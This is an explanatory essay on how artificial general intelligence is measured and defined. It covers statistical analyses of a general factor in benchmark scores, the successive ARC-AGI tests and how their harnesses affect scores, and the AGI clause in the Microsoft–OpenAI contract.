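David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected the published scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). For these models, the first component explained 90% of the variance and weighted all five benchmarks almost equally.

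He then grouped the models into four periods by how developers were building them. He left GPQA Diamond out of this comparison, which raised the number of models to 22.

| Period | Main development | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Larger models, early training on human feedback | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large models at several laboratories | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
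| April to September 2024 | More competition, models that use only some of their parts at a time | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | Reasoning models | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to every laboratory following the same approach of bigger models and more data, which improved everything at once. He takes the later decline as a sign that laboratories were specialising in areas such as long reasoning or code. He borrows Isaiah Berlin's contrast between the hedgehog, which knows one big thing, and the fox, which knows many things, and suggests that recent models are foxes that look like a hedgehog.

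The figure for reasoning models cannot support this conclusion. Krakauer tested what chance alone would produce by shuffling the scores within each column 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more. Chance can produce a high figure even more easily with four models, and Krakauer says he could not apply the test to them. The 64% is compatible with a strong general factor and with none. He calls the apparent split into two factors a descriptive observation.

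The evidence for the earlier decline is somewhat better. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. The shuffles confirm that both periods had a general factor, but they do not test whether it became weaker. A separate test found a turning point in early 2024, but it compared a series of samples, each made by adding one model to the previous sample, and Krakauer warns that such overlapping samples violate the usual assumptions. When he pooled the models from all periods, the share on four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout.

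Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the general factor and checking the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten became negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. Once a model's overall level is subtracted, better results on some tests have to be offset by worse results on others. With five tests of similar weight, the average has to be about −0.25, whether or not models trade some abilities for others.

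MATH scores still correlated with GPQA Diamond scores (0.59), and GSM8K scores with HumanEval scores (0.53), which suggests that difficult reasoning and routine execution are partly separate. But even this grouping was unstable, since the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the second and third periods.

If the general factor is to give AGI a stable meaning, its make-up matters as much as its strength. Krakauer reports that the factor's weights rotated by 6.4 degrees when the model DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample, and suggests that the meaning of general intelligence had changed. The rotation was much larger than any on the four-benchmark set, but it was still small. Two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical, so they would rank the models almost the same way.

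### Why scores rise and fall together

Later models are better at nearly everything, which by itself makes their scores on different tests correlate. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary would correlate strongly with running speed, because older children do better at both. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47–72% of the variance on each benchmark. After he subtracted this trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but every correlation remained positive. Time therefore explains some of the general factor, but probably not most of it.

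Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its benchmark data, where the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks is 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlate almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). This is some evidence of a general ability, but it does not remove the effect of time.

Overlapping training data is harder to rule out. Developers train their models on much of the same text from the internet, so knowledge of many subjects may improve together without any shared reasoning ability. Models trained on the same text could still score differently because they can differ in how much of it they absorb. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters (the weights and biases it learns in training). This correlation could arise because larger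 models absorb more knowledge or because they reason better.

Public leaderboards have a related problem because many of their entries are modified copies of the same few models. Counting each copy separately makes a sample look larger than it is. Ilić and Gignac cut their list from 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates, and the results were very similar to those for the larger samples from earlier stages of the filtering.

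Laboratories also train for benchmarks they know about, which can push correlations in either direction. Preparing a model for all the well-known benchmarks raises its scores together, while preparing it for only one raises that score alone and looks like specialisation. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematical problems. The rankings agreed much more closely after every model had practised on the task, so some of the apparent differences in ability came from differences in preparation.

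Saturation weakens correlations between benchmarks, because correlations depend on models having different scores. Suppose that models' abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points and that the random error on each test has a standard deviation of 3 points. Two tests of the same ability will then correlate at 0.96. If all the models improve until the standard deviation of their abilities is only 3 points, the correlation drops to 0.5. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance would fall from 97% to 63%, even though the tests still measured a single ability.

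Errors of this size are realistic. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, note that repeated runs of a model can differ by 1 to 3 points and that a different harness can change a score by more than 5 points. In Krakauer's sample, average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods. He recognises that saturated benchmarks are useless for this analysis but does not estimate how much of the decline they caused. Until someone repeats the comparison with harder tests and more models, saturation explains the decline as well as specialisation does.

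### Larger samples

The best-known earlier result comes from Ilić and Gignac, who analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. This is lower than Krakauer's 90% partly because the methods differ. Ilić and Gignac used a model that sets aside the overlap between very similar tests. The formula for principal component analysis would give about 75% for the same average correlation.

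Both figures are higher than the usual range for people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that AI tests are more reliable, because they can contain thousands of questions and models do not get tired. Among only the shorter tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. The tests were less varied than a full intelligence test, with no tasks on spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" instead of AGI. They also left open whether the models had intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skills acquired in training.

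Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research assembled a more recent and much more varied sample of 133 benchmarks and 84 models, including 51 reasoning models. They hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Their predictions were best when they used two factors. One is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The other separates coding and long-document benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics benchmarks, and does not rank models by overall strength.

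A model's scores on five benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of about 4 points. In a harder test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, using five of each model's own results and a table of scores that predated its release. The median error was still under 5 points. If reasoning models had split ability into unrelated parts, patterns learned from older models should have given much worse predictions.

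Only 23% of their table contains scores, and it includes weak older models that inflate the general factor. In the subsets with no missing scores, the first component explained 78–90% of the variance, but the subset with the most benchmarks (13) had only six models.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. They also found a strong general factor, closely tied to model size, along with smaller factors specific to each benchmark. The ability to follow precise instructions, for example, depended on how developers had fine-tuned a model, and size made no significant difference after the researchers accounted for general ability. When they ranked the models by the general factor, only one model from the top 1% of the leaderboard stayed there, although about 90% stayed within the top tenth. A general score is therefore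 more useful for separating strong models from weak ones than for identifying the best.

Such results depend on which tests researchers include. An earlier study led by Burnell found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) in the scores of 29 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between this finding and Ilić and Gignac's single factor to unsuitable samples of models and tests. One factor can also explain a high percentage of the variance when the tests are narrow. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component explained 95% of the variance for ten models, but every task was about cybersecurity.

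A standard set of benchmarks can miss some abilities. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental functions. The models' overall results on these tests correlated strongly with their benchmark averages (0.86), but their results on Raven's puzzles in picture form hardly did (0.09). Ten models are too few for precise estimates, though the contrast is large.

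The models also struggled with different things than people did. People solved 81% of the picture puzzles but only about 44% of versions made of letters and symbols, while models generally did better with text than with images. In a game that involved searching boxes for hidden tokens, people mainly struggled to remember where they had looked. The models had a complete record of their moves but often failed to use it. On one version of the game, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture. A factor that ranks models well may therefore be a poor guide to how they compare with people.

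### Epoch AI's single capability scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmark results, takes a general factor as its starting point. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They estimate each score as:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
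- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise once capability approaches the difficulty.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, to 0 and its slope to 1. They estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the two models would score 3% and 65%. Since many models have scores on more than one benchmark, researchers can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together and then compare models that have no test in common.

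The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". The formula still works well, accounting for 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The scale also still worked when methods changed, since reasoning models set all the new records after October 2024 and fitted on it. The errors show some specialisation, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

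Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this exception. The first component explained about half of the variance in scores across a varied set of benchmarks. The second component was barely distinguishable from chance. It combined strength in agentic tasks with weakness in vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Claude models at the time.

The essay offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The essay counts Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's heavy investment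 in coding had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

AI models' scores on different tests may rise together because they reflect one general ability, or because developers with large budgets improve many separate skills. Psychologists have a similar dispute over g, the general factor in human test scores. The answer affects how well models can be expected to do on new tasks. If the scores reflect one general ability, a model with a high general score should do well at work that nobody trained it for. If they reflect separate skills, it should do well only where a developer has made the effort. A benchmark unlike anything in the training data could help decide between these explanations, but outsiders usually don't know what that data contains.

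### What a general factor implies about a threshold for AGI

A strong general factor would justify summarising a model with one number and using that number to predict its scores on similar tests, but it would not establish what number counts as AGI. People have general intelligence in the psychologists' sense whether they score high or low, and Ilić and Gignac note that a definition of AGI based on correlations would also apply at every level of performance. Weak models from 2023 would then show AGI as clearly as the best models of 2026. In Krakauer's results, the factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when models were much less capable than later ones.

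The available scales have no natural threshold either. Krakauer's general score runs from 0 for the weakest model in his sample to 100 for the strongest, which is o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024. Epoch AI chose the units of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150, and the index has no maximum. A threshold set at the average human score would depend on the choice of tests because, as the picture puzzles show, the version of a test that people find harder can be the one that models find easier.

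A general factor also describes differences between models, not the make-up of any one model. If every laboratory released an identical system, no general factor could be found, however capable the system was, because the scores would not differ.

A general factor can exist even when models are far better at some skills than at others. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and three successive models score 70%, 80% and 90% in mathematics and 20%, 30% and 40% in office work. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and the first component explains 100% of the variance, because standardising the scores in each subject removes the 50-point gap between them. Even with a perfect general factor, models could meet definitions of AGI that emphasise different skills years apart.

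## The ARC-AGI tests and their successive versions

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a test meant to be unlike anything AI systems had seen in training. It grew into the ARC-AGI series (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), which reached its third version in March 2026. AI systems did badly on each version at first, but the best model now scores above 95% on all three. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed the same while the tests and methods have changed.

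### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at one task by building in knowledge about it or by supplying enough training data, so playing Go well does not show that a system can learn anything else.

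A fair comparison of two learners therefore has to account for what they knew beforehand, how much practice they had, the range of tasks, and how far each task differs from what they have already met. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. If its programmer had secretly given it a good strategy, the comparison would be unfair.

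This definition gave Chollet an answer to the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, probably using abilities that would help her learn other things. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because its programmers did most of the learning. Chollet concluded that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of skills. Since the definition doesn't depend on how a system works, it applies equally to hand-written rules, neural networks and whatever replaces them.

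*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. An experienced judge who learns new things slowly may still be intelligent in the ordinary sense.

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, defines an AGI as a system that could learn every skill people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do.

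### The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1

Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles by hand for the first version, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One of the public puzzles works like this:

1. The first pair consists of a small grid, three squares by three, and a large grid, nine by nine. Some squares of the small grid are coloured and the rest are black.
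2. The large grid divides into nine blocks, one for each square of the small grid.
3. Where the small grid has a coloured square, the matching block is a copy of the whole small grid. Where it has a black square, the whole block is black.
4. The other pairs show different patterns but fit the same rule.
5. The test-taker receives a new small grid and has to draw the large one.

The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge. Chollet tried to limit what test-takers need to "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, which psychologists think people have from birth or soon after. The rule changes from one puzzle to the next, so memorised answers are little help.

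The table compares the first AI scores on each version with those of GPT-6.2, which ARC Prize's *Results* lists under 17 November 2026.

| Version | What was new | Human results | First AI scores | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Inferring a rule from a few examples | About 30 seconds per puzzle | 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Several rules at once or in sequence | About 5 minutes per puzzle, 60% average score | 0% for plain LLMs, single digits for reasoning models | 95.8% |
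| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.1–0.5% | 100% |

The program that scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 searched through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Larger LLMs brought little improvement. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score reached only about 34%. Later in 2024, the top competition entry scored 55.5%. The main advance that year was test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights on a puzzle's examples before answering it. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, then brought another large improvement.

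This history supports Chollet's claim that the test measured something besides stored knowledge, because scores rose most when systems began to adapt to each puzzle as they worked on it. But ARC-AGI-1 can no longer rank the best models, since recent ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5%.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of bought skill

The second version kept the grids but required longer reasoning. ARC Prize (2025) included only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, while people averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

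The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% with a small model that combined test-time training with artificially generated practice puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies another method, the refinement loop, as the main theme of 2025. In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it and revises it, often many times. The top entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Another leading system used several agents to write and test small programs, and a further agent to revise their answers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes that system's 87% score on the public leaderboard to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

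A high score on new puzzles may still reflect extensive training on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, most new puzzles of the same type will resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes that such training, deliberate or not, affected scores on both grid tests. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much they raised its scores.

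Some researchers deliberately limit what a system learns beforehand. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half and solved 44% of a public set of the original puzzles. He considers the test unsaturated in terms of data efficiency if LLMs and systems trained on many synthetic puzzles are excluded. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, for $0.000035 per puzzle. By Chollet's definition, either system could be a more efficient learner than an LLM that scores 95%, but the leaderboard cannot show whether it is because scores are not adjusted for what each system knew beforehand.

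### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces puzzles with short games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, but they get no instructions and are not told the goal. They have to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The foundation kept 110 games private and made them different from the 25 public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

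Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished. On this basis, the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI takes:

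level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI takes, not counting any thinking between moves, and h is roughly the median number among the people who finished the level. If h is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An AI that takes fewer than h actions gets only a small bonus. Later levels count for more than early ones.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%. The foundation studied 160 of their games and attributed the low scores to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Two months later, OpenAI found another cause when it examined the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The test's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record grew too long, the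 harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the model's weights unchanged.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, produced a similar gap in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

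With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with no reasoning. In the adapter run with the most reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the software around the model. This is only partly fair, because the adapter contains no hints about the games, and the human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The criticism applies better to a harness written specially for the games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that its designers had supplied a strategy for some games and not for others.

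The standard harness is still useful because it measures how well a model can perform when relying on its own written notes. The choice of harness can change which model scores higher. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%, according to Faisal. In ARC Prize's list of best results, GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.7%. Each ranking reflects a decision about what counts as one system as well as the models' fixed abilities.

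Action counts also leave out much of what Chollet meant by efficiency. They measure how much experience a player needs within a new game, and Astra did better than people on that measure. But the counts exclude Astra's earlier training and its computation between moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the set's 55 games, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

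ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems, even after the systems learned to win. But once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally needed about as few actions as a person.

### A moving target or a better measure

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. The new version focuses on what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports plans for annual versions up to ARC-AGI-5.

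To a sceptic, the successive versions look like moving the goalposts. In April 2026, Semafor covered ARC-AGI-3 under the headline "AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives". A model passed the test five months later, and the test's makers began work on a harder one. They also look for tasks that current AI does poorly, which partly explains the low scores at each launch. In their own paper, they call the remaining gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target".

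The foundation's defenders can reply that the definition has not changed and that the newer tests measure the same thing better. A static puzzle gives the learner well-chosen examples, whereas people often have to find their own, so a test of learning that includes exploration is closer to what Chollet described in 2019. Making the private games unlike the public ones also addressed a known fault in the grid tests.

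The second reading fits the first three versions well but may fit the fourth less well. The series began with the principle "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", and few people regularly come up with original ideas. If most people fail ARC-AGI-4, an AI's failure will not show that it lacks an ordinary human ability. The reading would fit better if the designers can find tasks that require only small inventions most people can manage.

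ARC Prize measures the distance to AGI by the tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Once nobody could find any more such tasks, the series would have to end and the foundation would consider AGI achieved. Under this rule, failing a version is evidence that a system is not an AGI, but passing one proves little, since a harder version may follow.

The rule gives AGI a stable meaning but makes its arrival hard to recognise. Designers might fail to think of new tasks even though suitable ones still exist. They also have to decide which tasks count. Clearing a table is easy for most people and difficult for many robots, but the ARC tests exclude physical work. A system with uneven abilities could also transform science and still not qualify as AGI, because the rule is not met while AI still fails even one easy task.

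### Other definitions based on adaptation

Pei Wang, who introduced the 2012 volume on AGI with Goertzel, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Those resources include time, so an intelligent system must cope with problems that arrive before it is ready. ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests this, because nothing in a game changes until the player acts. Wang also defines intelligence without comparing it to people's, so his definition is not tied to human limits, but it provides no human threshold for AGI.

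The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also understands intelligence as adaptation and describes an AGI as an artificial scientist. The games require a little of what scientists do, since players have to form and test hypotheses. But a scientist also decides which questions are worth asking, while each game has a winning condition that its designers chose in advance.

The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, an older test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, is closer to ARC-AGI-3. According to the AGI Society, it measures how well an agent adapts to automatically generated interactive environments. It is designed for agents of very different abilities and speeds. A program can generate new environments without waiting for designers to see what current AI cannot do, but somebody still has to decide what kinds of environment it should generate.

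## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

The designers of a test can replace it when they think it no longer measures AGI, but a company that has put AGI into a contract needs the other party's agreement to change how it is judged. From 2019 to 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built an AGI, with billions of dollars potentially at stake. The two companies twice changed how they would decide whether it had, and then made OpenAI's payments independent of the answer.

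### The charter and the first contract

OpenAI published its charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. In it, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." and commits to making sure that everyone benefits from it. OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AGI first, typically once it has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Only OpenAI would interpret these terms, and no investor's returns depended on them yet.

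That changed in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. OpenAI (2019) said it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

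When Brockman announced the deal, he described AGI differently from the charter, as a system that would master fields of study to the level of a world expert, and more of them than a single person could. He compared it to a tool with the combined "skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". A system could do that and still be unable to do most paid jobs, many of which are physical. The contract, which became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, used almost the same wording as the charter. *The Verge*'s report *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter says "systems", so read literally, a collection of specialised systems could satisfy the charter without satisfying the contract.

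In 2023 VentureBeat reported OpenAI's position that the six directors of its nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, the purpose was to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler notes that the board had to consult Microsoft, but he calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest. If the board declared AGI, OpenAI stood to regain control of its most valuable technology, and Microsoft could lose access to it just as it became most useful.

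Microsoft's executives had reasons to accept this risk. In a 2018 discussion included in court documents reviewed by GeekWire, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, recalled that on a visit to OpenAI he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". A clause about AGI would matter little if AGI was far away. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected most of the money to come from cloud computing sales rather than from the investment itself. Its technology chief, Kevin Scott, had become very worried about Google's lead in AI.

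### What counts as most economically valuable work

The charter's definition does not depend on any particular AI method, but someone has to decide how to count work before they can measure whether a system meets it.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Forty do office work for $80,000 a year each, and 60 work in construction and care for $30,000 each. An AI system outperforms people at all of the office work and none of the rest. That is 40% of the work measured by number of workers, but 64% measured by wages ($3.2 million out of $5 million), so the system is an AGI only by the second measure.

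The phrase has no exception for physical work, although many later definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks. Unpaid work is also a problem because parents caring for their own children do valuable work that has no price. "Outperform" is unclear too. A system might do a job better than people but at ten times the cost, and the people it is compared with might be average workers, experts, or workers who use AI themselves.

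The date of measurement matters even more, because automation changes what work is worth. In the example, suppose that competition between AI companies cuts the price of office work by 90%. The same amount of office work is now worth $320,000, while construction and care are still worth $1.8 million. The AI's share of economically valuable work falls from 64% to 15%, so a system that met the definition no longer does, although its abilities have not changed. This resembles the AI effect, except that the cause is a change in prices, whereas with chess it was a change in critics' opinions.

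If cheap office work led customers to buy 20 times as much of it, spending on it would double to $6.4 million, and the AI's share would rise to 78% instead of falling. Whether the system counted as an AGI would then depend on customer demand.

One could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and their values at a certain date, as statisticians fix a basket of goods to track prices. A list from 2018 would keep the standard still but would gradually stop describing the economy. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, and a machine that outperformed them at that work would hardly count as generally intelligent today. Neither the charter nor the definition quoted from the contract includes a date.

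### The $100 billion threshold

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the companies made a new agreement that year but did not publish it. In December 2024 The Information reported on its terms, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would achieve AGI under the agreement only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

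According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit condition was added to the charter's definition and did not replace it, as people often say it did. A system would have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate the required profits. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. But the condition required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could in principle have claimed to meet it early, based on a forecast.

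Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A narrow system that designed successful drugs might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do almost any job might earn little if several rivals sold equally good ones at close to cost. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns when it created a for-profit arm in 2019, and $100 billion was roughly the point at which the early investors could receive everything they were owed. The board could still declare AGI, but the threshold gave Microsoft some protection against losing access before OpenAI could pay it in full.

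### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a public mission as well as profit. GeekWire reports that the 2019 agreement gave Microsoft the right to block the change, and that a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. Microsoft was therefore in a strong position to renegotiate.

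Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The published terms describe no way for Microsoft or the panel to begin the process. Microsoft also secured a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access. It gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, subject to limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology.

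A verified declaration would still have cost Microsoft its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts at roughly 20%. OpenAI's revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025, so the share would have been worth about $4 billion a year. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the declaration.

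The companies announced a procedure for verifying a declaration of AGI but did not define the term or name the panel's members, although TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* suggested that the deal helped cement the definition. Siegler doubted that experts could define AGI when the companies could not. The panel might not have needed a general definition, since judges and arbitrators regularly rule on vague terms such as "reasonable". Its ruling would have settled who owed money to whom, but researchers could still have disagreed about whether the system was an AGI.

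On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding, including a large investment from Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. The companies again did not publish the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would apply the charter's wording, the $100 billion condition or both.

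The Amazon deal may have contained a similar trigger. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had relayed a report that $35 billion of the money could depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. According to GeekWire, Amazon's filings list two triggers, an IPO and a milestone whose definition is blacked out. Altman denied that the milestone was AGI.

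### The terms of April 2026

The February assurance held until 27 April, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. The table compares the published terms with those of October.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
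| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Cloud services that can offer OpenAI's models to developers | Only Microsoft's until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

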